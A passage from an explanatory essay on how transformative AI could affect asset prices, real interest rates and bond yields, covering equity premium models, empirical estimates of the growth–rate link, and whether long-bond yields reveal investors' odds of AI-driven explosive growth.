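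A deeper problem is that the method assumes the required return stays the same when expected growth rises. Wachter and Wachter drop that assumption later in the paper, when they calculate interest rates and the equity premium for an economy with an elasticity of intertemporal substitution of 1. In that economy, a claim on total consumption costs 49.5 times yearly consumption whatever the chance of a boom, just as the simple formula gives 50 when γ is 1. High valuations of the market as a whole would therefore not be evidence about expected growth. The capital-spending calculation avoids this problem because the required return cancels out.

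Their main result is that the equity premium rises by three percentage points when AI has become the entire economy. The table shows their results for risk aversion of 3 and a 4% yearly chance of a boom.

| AI's share of output | Riskless rate | Equity premium |
|---|---|---|
| No chance of a boom | 3.63% | 0.39% |
| 8% | 3.81% | 0.42% |
| 19% | 4.00% | 0.55% |
| 39% | 4.18% | 1.00% |
| 100% | 4.16% | 3.53% |

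The premium rises because shares pay off in a boom, when people already have plenty. In the last row, a boom nearly doubles consumption, which makes an extra dollar worth about 14% of its former value. Investors pay little in advance for that gain, so most of it adds to the average return. In a year with neither a boom nor a disaster, shares earn about 4.5%, barely more than the riskless rate. An investor who holds shares for twenty years has a 44% chance of seeing no boom, and could then wrongly conclude that the premium had disappeared.

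The model produces almost none of the premium that investors have earned in the past, a long-standing problem called the equity premium puzzle, so the increases it predicts are more useful than the levels. Those increases also conflict with Chen's results. Wachter and Wachter expect AI to make shares riskier and so raise their average return, while Chen expects AI shares to earn less than others because they act as insurance. They disagree about whether shareholders will be richer or poorer after a breakthrough. In Maresca's 2026 model, where shareholders receive the gains and workers own only bonds, the premium rises to over 20%.

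### Land, commodities and ordinary firms

When γ is 1, expected growth in total consumption doesn't affect the price of any asset whose income is a share of consumption. The price is current consumption divided by ρ, times the asset's average future share, with later years discounted at rate ρ. Suppose landowners receive 5% of consumption and everyone learns that their share will rise permanently to 10% in ten years. With ρ at 2%, the discounted average share is 9.1%, so land prices rise by 82% on the day of the news. If the share is expected to stay at 5%, news that growth will rise to 30% doesn't change land prices.

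Land could gain a larger share because AI can multiply workers and machines but not land. Chow and colleagues say its value could "skyrocket" if AI replaces labour while land stays essential. They warn that this depends on how production works, which is highly uncertain, and that land loses its value if people die out. If AI made remote places as useful as city centres, land in the centres might lose value even as land in general gained.

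Commodities are harder to forecast because a stored commodity pays no income, so holding it is worthwhile only if its price rises as fast as other investments grow. A tonne of metal that will sell for $40,000 in twenty years is worth about $22,000 today at an interest rate of 3%, but only about $6,000 at 10%. If the rate rises from 3% to 10%, the expected future price has to be nearly four times as high to keep today's price unchanged. Cheaper mining or a new substitute would lower the expected future price.

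Some investors may want risky assets as protection rather than for growth. According to *Finance in a Time of Disruptive Growth* (Panageas and Garleanu, 2017), more displacement leads investors to put money into commercial property, commodities and private equity, and also into riskless assets, which lowers the riskless rate. Property is probably the most practical of these for ordinary households, since a home also protects its owner against rising rents.

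Ordinary companies would use AI without selling it. Competition would probably pass much of the benefit to their customers, and new rivals might take some of their business. If their share of consumption halved ten years from now, the rule for γ = 1 implies that their share prices would fall 41% immediately. In the model of Pástor and Veronesi, shares in the old economy decline slowly from the moment adoption becomes possible. In Chen's model, the risk of a break raises their price-dividend ratio from 9.5 to 13.3, because even a 20% rise in dividends is valuable to investors who have lost income. An index of ordinary companies is therefore a poor bet on AI in either direction, and it would be hard to infer investors' expectations from its price.

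## Checking the link between growth and interest rates against past data

The Ramsey rule explains the level of interest rates poorly, but a forecaster who starts from today's yield needs only k, the rise in the real rate for each extra percentage point of growth. Economists have tried to estimate k using American data going back to 1890, surveys from 89 countries and seven centuries of government borrowing. They disagree about whether k is even positive, partly because they measured the real rate in different ways.

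### Measuring a past real rate

Nobody recorded what lenders in 1917, for example, expected prices to do, so researchers usually estimate old real interest rates by subtracting a statistical forecast of inflation from nominal rates. Hamilton, Harris and colleagues (2015), in *The Equilibrium Real Funds Rate*, do this for 17 countries, with data going back as far as 1800. For each year, they use the latest thirty years of inflation to fit an equation that predicts one year's inflation from the year before, then use it to forecast the next year's.

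Such forecasts can be badly wrong in unusual times. *Some Evidence on Secular Drivers of U.S. Safe Real Rates* (Lunsford and West, 2018) uses a similar method for the United States from 1890 to 2016. It estimates a real rate of −17.7% for 1917, because prices rose by 20% that year and the equation projected that similar inflation would continue. Lenders are unlikely to have expected to lose a sixth of their purchasing power within a year.

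Surveys avoid this problem but exist only for recent decades. In September 2023, American consumer prices had risen by 3.7% over the past year. Chow and colleagues point out that a simple equation would have projected that rate to continue, while professional forecasters expected 2.7%. The two methods give real rates one percentage point apart, the same difference that one point of growth makes when k is 1. Chow and colleagues make the same objection to the long histories by Paul Schmelzing and by Borio and co-authors (2022), which also forecast inflation from its own past.

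Default risk distorts old data too. Schmelzing's real rates jump during the Napoleonic Wars, probably because lenders doubted that governments would repay. For modern bonds in 62 countries, Chow and colleagues estimate this risk from the price of credit default swaps, which insure lenders against default. They assume that lenders recover 60% of their money after a default. If the insurance costs 1% of the loan a year, the chance of default over ten years is then 22%. They subtract the yearly chance, a little over 2%, from the bond's yield.

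That subtraction looks too large. A lender who loses only 40% in a default expects to lose about 1% a year, which is the price of the insurance. Chow and colleagues report that their results stay significant and in the same direction when they subtract the insurance price instead, so the mistake probably affects the estimated level of real rates more than the sign of the slope.

### Long histories and their unstable correlations

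Hamilton and colleagues compare average growth with the average real interest rate over whole business cycles and over ten-year periods. The table shows how the correlation changes when they leave out a few observations that look unusual on a chart. A correlation of 1 would mean that growth and rates move together perfectly, and −1 that they move in exactly opposite directions.

| American data | Correlation | Left out | New correlation |
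|---|---|---|---|
| 7 business cycles, quarterly | −0.40 | Cycle ending in 1981 | 0.32 |
| 29 business cycles, annual from 1869 | 0.23 | Peaks of 1920 and 1948 | −0.23 |
| Ten-year averages, quarterly | 0.39 | Years after 2007 | −0.19 |
| Ten-year averages, annual | −0.25 | 1930–1950 | 0.31 |

Hamilton and colleagues find a positive correlation across rich countries in all four periods they try, the longest being 1971 to 2014. But in the sample that starts in 1984, the correlation turns negative without Australia. They chose which points to drop after seeing the charts, and a weak correlation among seven points will nearly always change sign if the right one is removed. The exercise therefore doesn't show that k is zero. It does support their conclusion that influences other than growth dominated average real rates, and their warning that a slowdown in growth need not lower rates within a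 decade.

Lunsford and West test more than thirty possible influences on real interest rates. Growth in GDP and consumption has little correlation with real rates over the whole period, though the correlation is positive after 1950. Growth in total hours worked is correlated with higher rates in both periods, and a larger share of people aged 40 to 64, who save the most, is correlated with lower rates.

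Lunsford and West find that growth in total factor productivity has a negative correlation with real rates in both periods and on all three of their measures. This is their most awkward result for forecasters of AI, because AI would presumably raise total factor productivity, which is the part of output that extra hours and machines do not explain. The Great Depression and the Second World War explain part of the correlation, since productivity grew fast then while rates were low for other reasons. But productivity growth also rose while real rates fell from the mid-1980s to the mid-2000s, and Lunsford and West leave the explanation to future research.

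The 127 years of data contain only 12 separate decades. Because so few observations are rarely conclusive, the paper calls a correlation significant if its 68% confidence interval excludes zero. When there is no link, this happens by chance about one time in three.

Rogoff, Rossi and Schmelzing (2022), in *Long-Run Trends in Long-Maturity Real Rates 1311-2022*, study a much longer period, using rates on long-term government debt instead of short-term rates. They find that real rates have fallen by about 1.7 percentage points a century, while growth in output and population has mostly risen. According to NBER's *The Real Interest Rate Decline in Long Historical Perspective*, the trend does not show up in data from the last 150 years alone.

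This record includes the industrial revolution, the benchmark for transformative AI. Rogoff and colleagues find consistent breaks in real rates only around the Black Death and in 1557, when several large borrowers defaulted at once. But the industrial revolution raised world growth by only about one percentage point. If k is 1, that should have raised rates by one point, while the downward trend lowered them by two or three over the same period. Rogoff and colleagues suggest that the trend could come from government debt becoming safer and easier to trade. It could also come from people becoming more patient as they grew wealthier. The episode is therefore weak evidence against the rule, and it doesn't support the rule either.

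### Why growth and rates can move in opposite directions

Real rates can be high while growth is low for a year or two even if the Ramsey rule is exactly right. Suppose that consumption grows by 2% a year, k is 1 and the real rate is normally 3%, and the central bank then raises its nominal rate. If every price and wage adjusted at once, inflation would rise by the same amount and the real rate would stay at 3%. But firms change their prices only occasionally, so the real rate rises, say to 5% for two years.

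At a real interest rate of 5%, people want their consumption to grow by 4% a year. When the rate rises to that level, they cut their spending by about 4% at once and then increase it by 4% a year. One year after the rise, consumption is back where it started, so measured growth for the year is zero despite the 5% real rate. After two years, consumption has returned to its old path. The first year's figures seem to contradict the rule, even though it held at every moment after the cut.

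Because this effect fades once prices have adjusted, Chow and colleagues want tests to use long-term yields and long-term expectations. Hamilton and colleagues use short-term policy rates, and Lunsford and West mostly use three-month Treasury bills, both of which closely follow central bank policy. The troublesome cycle that ended in 1981 lasted little more than a year, while the Federal Reserve was raising rates to stop inflation. Averaging over a decade reduces this effect but doesn't remove it, since a central bank can keep rates high or low for years.

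Realised growth is also an imperfect substitute for the growth lenders expected. If a financial crisis makes growth over a decade much lower than anybody foresaw, that low growth does little to explain the yields investors accepted at the start of the decade.

### The tests by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish

*AGI and the EMH*, an essay by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, charts the yield on inflation-linked bonds against growth over the following ten, fifteen or twenty years. The bonds are American (from 1999), British (from 1985), Canadian (from 1991) and Australian (from 1995). Higher yields went with higher later growth. On the fitted line, a ten-year real yield of 1.6% corresponds to growth of 2.6% over the next decade, and a yield of −0.2% to growth of 0.7%, so each additional percentage point of yield went with about one more percentage point of growth.

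That slope predicts growth from yields, the reverse of k. Inverting it gives about 0.95, but the slope from growth to yields must be lower than that because the points scatter around the line. The chart also contains less information than the number of dots suggests, because neighbouring dots cover overlapping periods and growth in the four countries moves together. Even Britain, with the longest record, has fewer than four non-overlapping decades.

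To get a larger sample, the essay compares nominal ten-year bond yields with later nominal GDP growth in 39 rich countries since 1954. The two are also positively correlated, but inflation raises both, and Chow and colleagues consider this much weaker evidence. Greece is an outlier because fear of default raised its yields while its output shrank.

Chow and colleagues ran more careful tests in their November 2023 paper, using Consensus Economics' regular surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries about growth and inflation over the next ten years. They measure the real yield in two ways: from inflation-linked bonds in 14 countries, and by subtracting forecasters' expected inflation from the yield on ordinary ten-year bonds. Then they estimate how much higher the real yield is when expected growth is one percentage point higher. They repeat this using changes in yields and expected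 growth from one survey to the next, over two years, and over five years. The table shows the estimated slopes, with standard errors in brackets.

| Comparison | Linked bonds, GDP growth | Linked bonds, consumption growth | Ordinary bonds, GDP growth | Ordinary bonds, consumption growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | 0.60 (0.08) | 0.65 (0.07) | 0.19 (0.04) | 0.19 (0.04) |
| Change between surveys | 0.99 (0.26) | 0.50 (0.22) | 0.42 (0.12) | 0.23 (0.09) |
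| Two-year change | 0.41 (0.15) | 0.44 (0.15) | 0.33 (0.16) | 0.28 (0.15) |
| Five-year change | 0.40 (0.18) | 0.63 (0.14) | 0.89 (0.22) | 0.82 (0.21) |

All sixteen slopes are positive, and fifteen are significant at the 5% level. The twelve slopes for changes average 0.53. Chow and colleagues trust these more than the slopes for levels, because errors in measuring a country's default risk partly cancel out when they compare the country with itself over time. The results for levels look unreliable. With expected GDP growth of 2%, the fitted line for inflation-linked bonds gives a real yield of −0.9%, perhaps partly because the default correction was too large.

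Expected growth explains at most 10% of the variation in five-year changes in yields, and 1 to 6% of the variation in changes over shorter periods. Investors could be pricing in considerably more or less growth, and no one could tell from yields alone.

Professional forecasters are not the people who buy the bonds. If their answers measure investors' beliefs with random error, the estimated slope is too low and the method underestimates k. This noise should matter less over longer periods, and the slopes for ordinary bonds do rise from 0.42 and 0.23 between surveys to 0.89 and 0.82 over five years.

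Other features push the estimated effect of growth up. Populations aged during the same decades, which slowed growth and increased saving, so the estimate may include part of the effect of ageing. The standard errors are probably too small. They allow for errors that persist from one survey to the next, but yields around the world also rise and fall together, so the 14 countries are not independent samples.

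Ageing and other factors that affect both growth and saving would matter less if researchers could find news that changes only expected growth. Chow and colleagues propose using announcements of new patents, building on work by Kogan and others (2017). A burst of valuable patents should raise growth forecasts for reasons unrelated to how much people want to save, and it resembles news about AI more closely than a change in a forecaster's survey answer does. The introduction to the 2023 paper lists patents as part of its evidence, but the section meant to report the results says only that the work is in progress. The abstract's claim that higher growth expectations cause higher interest rates therefore goes beyond the estimates in that version.

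There is even less evidence on extinction risk, the other route by which AI could raise rates. Chow and colleagues know of no direct test, so they rely on studies of how individuals behave when their life expectancy changes. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment became available nearby. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Across 19 rich countries in the 1980s, people tended to save less where fear of nuclear war was greater. These findings support the idea that people invest less in a future they may not see, but none of the studies measured interest rates.

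### From half a point of growth to twenty-eight

Chow and colleagues exclude extreme observations, in which expected growth changed by more than half a percentage point between one survey and the next, or the real yield by more than three points. When they include these cases, the slopes keep their signs and most remain significant. But a jump from 2% growth to 30% is 56 times the largest change in expected growth that they keep when estimating the survey-to-survey slopes. No large economy has sustained growth near 30%, and few have sustained even 8%.

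The closest cases are economies that were catching up with richer ones. Japan in the 1960s and China in the decades after 1980 grew by about 10% a year. With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, the rule predicts a real return for savers close to 11% (a little less after allowing for population growth). Savers earned far less, because both governments held down deposit rates and restricted people's investments abroad. Since policy set these rates, they don't show what savers would have demanded in a free market.

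Chinese households' saving is harder to dismiss. They saved a large part of their income at low rates while their incomes rose quickly, although consumption smoothing predicts they should have saved little. They may have doubted that the growth would last, or saved because they had no insurance against illness and could not easily borrow to buy a home. The 31% forecast depends on fast growth making people reluctant to save, and a decade or more of very fast growth in China did not do that.

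US output grew by more than 15% a year from 1941 to 1943, yet real interest rates were negative. Lunsford and West attribute the low rates of both world wars to financial repression, in which a government keeps interest rates down and sells its debt largely to buyers who have little choice. The Ramsey rule did not predict high rates anyway, because the war effort absorbed the extra output and consumption hardly grew in 1942 and 1943. But a government with large debts could also use financial repression during an AI boom, and bond yields would then stay low however much growth investors expected.

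Tests across countries may also understate how much a worldwide boom would affect interest rates. If one country expects fast growth, its people can borrow from savers elsewhere, which holds its interest rate down. They could not do this if AI sped up growth everywhere. Hamilton and colleagues find that the American real rate tends to return towards a long-run world rate, which suggests that much of the movement in rates is common across countries.

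The size of the change could also help, because Chow and colleagues expect 28 extra percentage points of growth to outweigh ageing and every other influence on yields. That is reasonable unless new products keep k close to zero.

### A slope for forecasting

For changes of one or two percentage points in expected growth, a k of about 0.5 with an error of 0.25 is a fair reading of the evidence. The error is the spread among the twelve slopes for changes, which is wider than most of their standard errors. Going two errors either side of 0.5 gives a range from 0 to 1, which includes the long histories that show no reliable link. Havranek's estimates for asset owners imply a value of 3, which is far outside that range.

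The median economist surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected rapid AI progress to add one percentage point to growth around 2050. With a k of 0.5, that would raise the real rate by half a point, give or take a quarter of a point. Ten-year TIPS yields rose by that much between August and November 2026, so nobody could detect such an effect in the market.

For a worldwide boom, k = 1 is still a reasonable central value, because noisy surveys and cross-border borrowing both make the estimates too low. The measured 0.5 is the low case. At 30% growth, an error of 0.25 in k puts the real rate off by 7.5 points, even if the relationship stays linear.

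Imprecision in k matters much less for long bonds when nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive. In the earlier example, with a 3% yearly chance of a jump to 30% growth, cutting k from 1 to 0.25 lowers the thirty-year yield only from 5.6% to 4.6%. Only a k very close to zero would leave the yield near the 3% expected without AI, and past data cannot rule out a k that low.

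## Inferring the chance of transformative AI from bond yields

Unless k is close to zero, investors who expect transformative AI should demand higher long-term real rates, so low rates are a sign that few investors expect it. Chow and colleagues made this argument in January 2023, after the 30-year US real yield ended 2022 at 1.6%.

### The argument from low rates

The argument has four premises:

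1. Transformative AI would either make the economy grow explosively or risk killing everyone.
2. People who expect either outcome save less, which raises long-term real rates.
3. Long-term real rates are low.
4. Bond markets use public information well, so their prices reflect what informed investors believe.

If all four hold, investors think transformative AI is unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years, and a forecaster should take their opinion into account. Someone who accepts the first three and still believes AI is close has to reject the fourth. In that case long-term bonds are overpriced, and betting against them should be profitable.

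The third premise was easy to defend when the essay came out. The 30-year real yield had averaged 0.7% in 2022. In autumn 2021 Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4%, and Austria's 100-year bond yielded less than 3% even though it offered no protection against inflation.

Chow and colleagues put arrival probabilities into an Euler equation, with ρ at 1% and γ at 1, to show how far yields were from the levels short timelines would imply. Growth is 1.8% a year until AI arrives. AI's arrival has a 15% chance of causing extinction and an 85% chance of starting 30% growth. Without AI, the model gives a real yield of 2.8%. The table shows how much each timeline adds to the 30-year yield.

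| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in 30-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 (based on Cotra's forecast) | about 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 |

The results depend little on the chance that AI causes extinction. When Chow and colleagues raised that chance from 0% to 100%, the yield in the Cotra case rose only from 5.8% to 6.3%. Adding a 20% chance that growth stops by 2053 reduced the rise in yield caused by expected AI to 2.1 percentage points in the same case.

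The bottom two rows are the strongest part of the case. Real yields in Chow and colleagues' data never went above 5%, so they concluded that investors gave very low odds to transformative AI within ten years. The top two rows are far less useful, because long-term yields move by half a percentage point or a full point for many reasons.

The economist Seth Benzell first dismissed the essay in a blog comment, writing "This is so dumb." He thought AI could take 60 or 70% of jobs and cut labour's share of income from 60% to 20% without raising interest rates much, because the world had so much savings available to invest. Halperin replied that such an economy would be very different from today's but would not be growing at 30% a year, which is the only case the essay addresses. Benzell accepted this. Low yields are therefore compatible with AI that puts most people out of work.

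### Halperin's view in 2026

When Halperin spoke to the Mercatus Center on 31 March 2026, the 30-year real yield had risen to 2.75%. He called this the highest in 20 to 25 years but still within the normal range. He infers that investors don't expect 30% growth in the next five or ten years, and perhaps not in the next twenty. He thinks a rapid acceleration is quite possible after that if AI comes close to automating all human work.

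In *Basil Halperin*, a podcast episode recorded when the 30-year real yield was 2.6%, the hosts, Benzell and Andrey Fradkin, pressed Halperin to convert yields into probabilities. He declined, saying that he sees the argument as a sanity check on the very shortest timelines and that macroeconomic models have a poor record of precise prediction. He added that another one-point rise would surprise and interest him, and that he would want to see yields at every maturity from one year to thirty. Fradkin doubted that yields would give an early warning at all. He argued that other statistics, such as spending on data centres and energy at 5 or 10% of GDP, would have shown 30% growth coming before most investors believed in it. Halperin replied that interest rates move when expectations change, whereas wages would fall only once the technology exists.

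Halperin's own odds come mostly from research on AI. He gave a 10 to 15% chance of things "getting really crazy" before 2030, 50 to 80% between 2035 and 2050, and the rest for later or never. One input was the length of software tasks that AI models can complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR. He took this length to be doubling every seven months. In November 2026, METR reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, so the same extrapolation would now give earlier dates.

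These odds are much higher than bond yields suggest. The lowest version puts 10% on arrival before 2030, 50% spread evenly over 2035 to 2050, and 40% on no arrival by 2056. If every investor believed this and expected 30% growth after arrival, the 30-year yield would be about 2.9 percentage points higher than without AI. A yield of 2.6% would then imply a yield of −0.3% without AI. Either investors are less convinced than Halperin, k is well below 1, or something else is holding yields down.

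### From a yield to a minimum probability

A forecaster who wants a number anyway can reverse the ceiling derived earlier for sudden breaks. If a chance p of arrival by year T can raise a yield by at most −ln(1 − p)/T, then a yield y that stands above its no-AI baseline y₀ implies

p ≥ 1 − e^(−T(y − y₀)),

provided that nothing else has moved the yield. The hard part is choosing y₀, the yield that investors would accept if they had never heard of transformative AI. The table applies the formula to the 30-year real yield on three dates. The December figure is an estimate that takes the nominal yield of 5.37% and assumes the same gap between nominal and real yields as in August.

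| Baseline without AI | March 2026 (2.75%) | August 2026 (2.96%) | December 2026 (about 3.15%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 31% | 35% | 39% |
| 2.0% | 20% | 25% | 29% |
| 2.5% | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| 3.0% | 0% | 0% | 4% |

Changing the baseline by one percentage point changes the inferred probability by more than twenty percentage points, and past yields don't establish which baseline is right. The 30-year real yield averaged about 1% in the middle of the 2010s, and using that as the baseline would put the December figure at 48%. But ten-year real yields in November 2026 were at their highest level since July 2002, when nobody was pricing in transformative AI, so a baseline of 3% is also reasonable.

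The formula can be badly misleading, as its result for 2022 shows. The 30-year real yield rose from −0.4% to 1.6% during that year. If the starting yield is the baseline, the formula implies that investors went from expecting no transformative AI to seeing at least a 45% chance of it within thirty years. Chow and colleagues attributed the rise to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy, which is far more plausible.

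The result is a minimum because the formula treats bonds as worthless after AI arrives. With the August yield and a 2% baseline, the minimum is 25%. If k is 1, the chance that fits the yield is 28% if growth jumps to 30%, 38% if it jumps to 10%, and 64% if it jumps to 5%. The same yield is therefore consistent with a modest chance of explosive growth or a good chance of an ordinary boom. Other preferences loosen the bound further. In Wachter and Wachter's model, a 4% yearly chance of a boom raises the riskless rate by about half a percentage point. From that increase, the formula would give a minimum of 14% over thirty years, although the true chance is about 70%.

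Halperin's claim concerns the maximum, though, and a maximum requires an assumption about how far other forces could be pushing yields down. If investors gave transformative AI a 50% chance within ten years and the same yearly chance afterwards, the 30-year yield would be about 6.5 points above its baseline. With a 2% baseline, the yield would be 8.5%, and other forces would have to be lowering it by more than five points to explain the observed yield. That is hard to believe if k is anywhere near 1. If investors instead gave it a 20% chance by the 2040s, other forces would need to lower the yield by only about one point, which is no larger than the uncertainty about the baseline. Yields are therefore good evidence against investors being confident that transformative AI is imminent, but nearly useless for deciding whether they put the chance over thirty years at 5% or 35%.

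The p in the formula is also an average across investors. If γ is 1 and investors trade freely, a bond's price is the wealth-weighted average of what each investor thinks it is worth. If the owners of a tenth of all wealth were certain that transformative AI was about to arrive and everyone else thought it never would, the bond's price would fall by 10% and its yield would rise by 0.35 points. Some very rich people could therefore be convinced that transformative AI is imminent without visibly affecting yields. Halperin told Benzell and Fradkin that he thinks of the market's belief as a wealth-weighted average, though he finds the theory of prices under disagreement surprisingly underdeveloped.

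### What else moves yields

Central banks have probably moved long yields more than AI has. Halperin estimates that long-term rates have risen 3 to 4 percentage points since the depths of the pandemic and thinks the fight against inflation explains most of the rise. Investors also demand a term premium, extra return for the risk that rates and inflation will change while they hold a long bond. This premium rises when investors are less sure where inflation is going, even if their growth forecasts stay the same. The fund manager PIMCO attributes the rise in long-term Treasury yields in 2026 mainly to changing expectations of Federal Reserve policy.

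News about deficits also moves yields. *America's Risky Debt* (Lustig, 2026) reports research on the days between 1997 and 2022 when investors learned of large future US deficits. Over those days, the ten-year nominal yield rose by a total of about 4.3 percentage points, and outstanding Treasury debt lost roughly 21% of its value. Yields still fell over the whole period because they fell by more on other days. The deficit news raised yields by increasing term premiums and expected inflation and by shrinking the convenience yield, which is the interest investors give up because Treasuries are safe and easy to sell.

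The convenience yield on Treasuries, measured as the extra yield on the safest company bonds after adjusting for default risk, was typically 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points before the 2008 financial crisis and has been close to zero since 2022. If this decline raised Treasury yields by half a point, the formula would treat the increase as a 14% chance of transformative AI within thirty years.

Yields also rise when investors sell bonds to raise cash. Between 9 and 18 March 2020, the ten-year yield jumped by 0.68 percentage points as investors panicked about Covid-19.

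AI companies' borrowing also pushes Treasury yields up, though analysts disagree about how much. Kitco's *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) partly blames a wave of bond issuance for Treasury yields being higher in June than at the start of the year. It quotes an investment manager who put AI capital spending at $750 billion to $850 billion a year and compared it to a federal stimulus package. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) explains that extra company debt raises Treasury yields most when investors treat the two as substitutes. Some investors probably did, because the best-rated AI borrowers paid only slightly more than the government. Since borrowing sped up in autumn 2025, many of these companies have had to pay rates closer to those of ordinary firms, so their bonds compete less directly with Treasuries. PIMCO calls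 the effect on 2026 yields overstated and expects any lasting change to take years.

Whatever its size, this effect should not count towards p, because it doesn't depend on AI ever transforming anything.

All these forces have raised yields, so they alone would make the probabilities in the table too high. Others may have lowered yields, such as frightened workers' demand for safe assets in Maresca's 2026 model. In the abstract in Marginal Revolution, Maresca advises caution about reading long-term yields as a signal of market expectations. In a separate article, PIMCO argues that AI may lower real neutral rates for some years even if it raises long-run growth, because worried people save more and investors become more hopeful about public finances.

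Financial repression can hold yields down too. The Federal Reserve capped long-term yields at 2.5% from 1942 to 1951, even when inflation reached 14% in 1947. According to Lustig, the Bank of Japan now owns more than half of Japan's government bonds, and the Federal Reserve could move in the same direction if it treats sudden falls in bond prices as market malfunctions and buys bonds to stop them.

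### Could faster growth make government debt safer?

Lustig, Kung and Paron (2026) make the most developed case for AI lowering yields in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, a post that tries to explain why Treasury yields have fallen around releases of new AI models. They argue that the drop may reflect good news about growth. The value of a Treasury bond depends on the government's future primary surpluses (taxes minus all spending except interest), and faster growth should increase those surpluses a great deal.

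Growth raises tax revenue much more than it raises spending. As incomes rise, households move into higher tax brackets, so revenue grows slightly faster than the economy. Spending on Medicare and Medicaid depends mainly on how many people are old or poor, and Congress sets most other programmes year by year. Social Security spending responds partly to growth, because a new retiree's first benefit depends on past wages but later increases follow prices. A 1% rise in GDP raises Social Security spending by only about 0.25% over a decade and by about 0.81% after thirty years.

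Lustig and colleagues estimate the effect on the value of the debt in three steps:

1. They take the Congressional Budget Office's thirty-year projections and discount each year's surplus at Treasury yields plus 2.6 points for risk. Projected deficits make the total −$12.5 trillion.
2. The market values the debt at $32.1 trillion, so investors must expect surpluses after 2055 that are worth $44.6 trillion today.
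3. They add 0.1 percentage points to yearly productivity growth and let real interest rates rise by about the same amount. The first total improves to −$11.2 trillion and the second hardly changes, so the debt is worth $1.3 trillion, or 4%, more.

With an extra half point of growth, the gain is $6.5 trillion, and federal debt rises from about 100% of GDP today to about 124% in 2055 instead of 172%. According to KfW (2026), the German state development bank, the Congressional Budget Office's baseline already assumes that AI adds 0.1 points a year to growth, while the Dallas Fed has estimated 0.3. An extra tenth of a point would therefore be a small surprise.

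The figures for yields are less reliable. Lustig and colleagues write that yields would fall by about 0.70 points if markets fully priced in the extra tenth, but their endnotes break down a fall of 1.01 points. The post also gives two values, 1.07 and 1.53, for the elasticity of tax revenue, the percentage by which revenue rises when GDP rises by 1%. The two elasticities have almost the same ratio as the two yield figures, so the post probably mixes two versions of the calculation, with 0.70 and 1.07 belonging together. Its budget figures are also inconsistent. Growth that is 0.1 points slower would reduce revenue by $572 billion and spending by $43 billion, yet widen the deficit by only $388 billion. Their later working paper, *U.S. Treasury Investors Are Long in AI* (May 2026), is a better source for exact figures.

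Even the smaller yield effect is too large to extrapolate to much bigger increases in growth. An extra half point of growth adds five times as much value to the debt as an extra tenth. If yields fell in proportion, they would drop by 3.5 to 5 points, leaving the ten-year nominal yield between zero and 1.4%. Investors cannot be demanding that much compensation for budget risk now, so they must either have priced in only a small part of the effect or doubt that the surpluses will appear.

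They have reason to doubt it. Congress responded to the surpluses of the late 1990s by cutting taxes in 2001 and 2003, and Lustig and colleagues name a repeat as the main risk to their argument. AI could also shift income from wages to profits, which the government may tax more lightly. The debt's entire current value comes from surpluses after 2055, so the calculation assumes a budget correction that nobody has planned.

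Andrews and Farboodi looked for evidence of the fiscal effect in the price of insurance against a US government default. If AI news made the debt safer, this insurance should have become cheaper around model releases, but it mostly did not. The fiscal effect could still be real, because Lustig reports that deficit news has moved Treasury yields for decades without any systematic effect on the price of this insurance.

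The fiscal argument matters less for inferring the chance of transformative AI than the size of the fiscal effect suggests. Most of a long bond's price comes from scenarios in which explosive growth has not arrived, and in those scenarios the government's budget is as bad as before. In scenarios where it has arrived, the government can easily pay, but the payment is worth very little by then.

The effect instead matters for the baseline yield. Suppose investors are fairly sure that AI will add a tenth of a point to growth, and this expectation has lowered long real yields by 0.7 points, from 2% to 1.3%. With the August yield of 2.96%, the minimum chance of transformative AI then rises from 25% to 39%. The true adjustment should be smaller, because Lustig and colleagues attribute almost two fifths of the yield fall to lower expected inflation, which doesn't affect inflation-linked bonds.

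### Betting against long bonds

Markets can be wrong for a long time if correcting them is expensive or slow. Chow and colleagues claimed that anyone who believes in short timelines should bet on rising real rates, and estimated how much money was at stake. Private investors held about $17 trillion of Treasuries. A three-percentage-point rise in yields would cut their value by about 12%, or $2 trillion. Slightly more than half of that loss, which Chow and colleagues rounded to $1 trillion, would come from bonds with more than ten years left to maturity.

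The simplest way to bet on rising yields is to sell short a fund that holds long-term inflation-linked bonds, which means borrowing shares in the fund, selling them and buying them back later, ideally for less. Some funds make the equivalent bet against ordinary Treasuries, and a few multiply the daily return by two or three. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wrote publicly that he had bet against 30-year government bonds. Chow and colleagues calculated that a three-percentage-point rise in yields would cut the inflation-linked fund's value by 60%, but their rule of thumb overstates large losses, and 45% is closer.

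The bet has made money since January 2023. A 30-year real bond with a single payment yielded 1.6% at the end of 2022. Someone who sold it short then could have bought it back in August 2026, at a yield of about 2.96%, for roughly 26% less after inflation, even though it was 3.6 years closer to paying out. The price had probably fallen a little further by December. The seller would also have earned interest on the cash and paid fees. But deficits, monetary policy or the disappearing convenience yield could have caused the whole fall, so the profit doesn't show that the believers in short timelines were right about AI.

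The timing was also lucky. Based on average yields in 2010 and 2012, the same bet placed in 2010 would have lost nearly half the bond's value within two years, and a lender might have demanded more collateral than the bettor had.

An investor who thinks transformative AI has a 3% chance of arriving each year, when market prices imply no chance, could bet on it by shorting long bonds. If long bonds and cash pay the same, she expects to gain about 3% a year on the amount she has shorted, nearly all of it in the year AI arrives. Fees and borrowing costs of 1% a year would take a third of that expected gain. If long bonds pay one point more than cash, she loses another third, because a short seller has to pay the bond's return. By her estimate, there is also a 74% chance that AI won't arrive within ten years and she will only have paid costs, and few fund managers could keep their clients that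 long without a gain.

She does much better if other investors adopt her view before AI arrives. If the 30-year yield rises from 3% to 5.6%, the level that fits her beliefs, the bond loses more than half its value. She is therefore betting on when other investors will change their minds, which may be harder to forecast than when AI will arrive. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that investors might never change their minds if AI killed everyone overnight.

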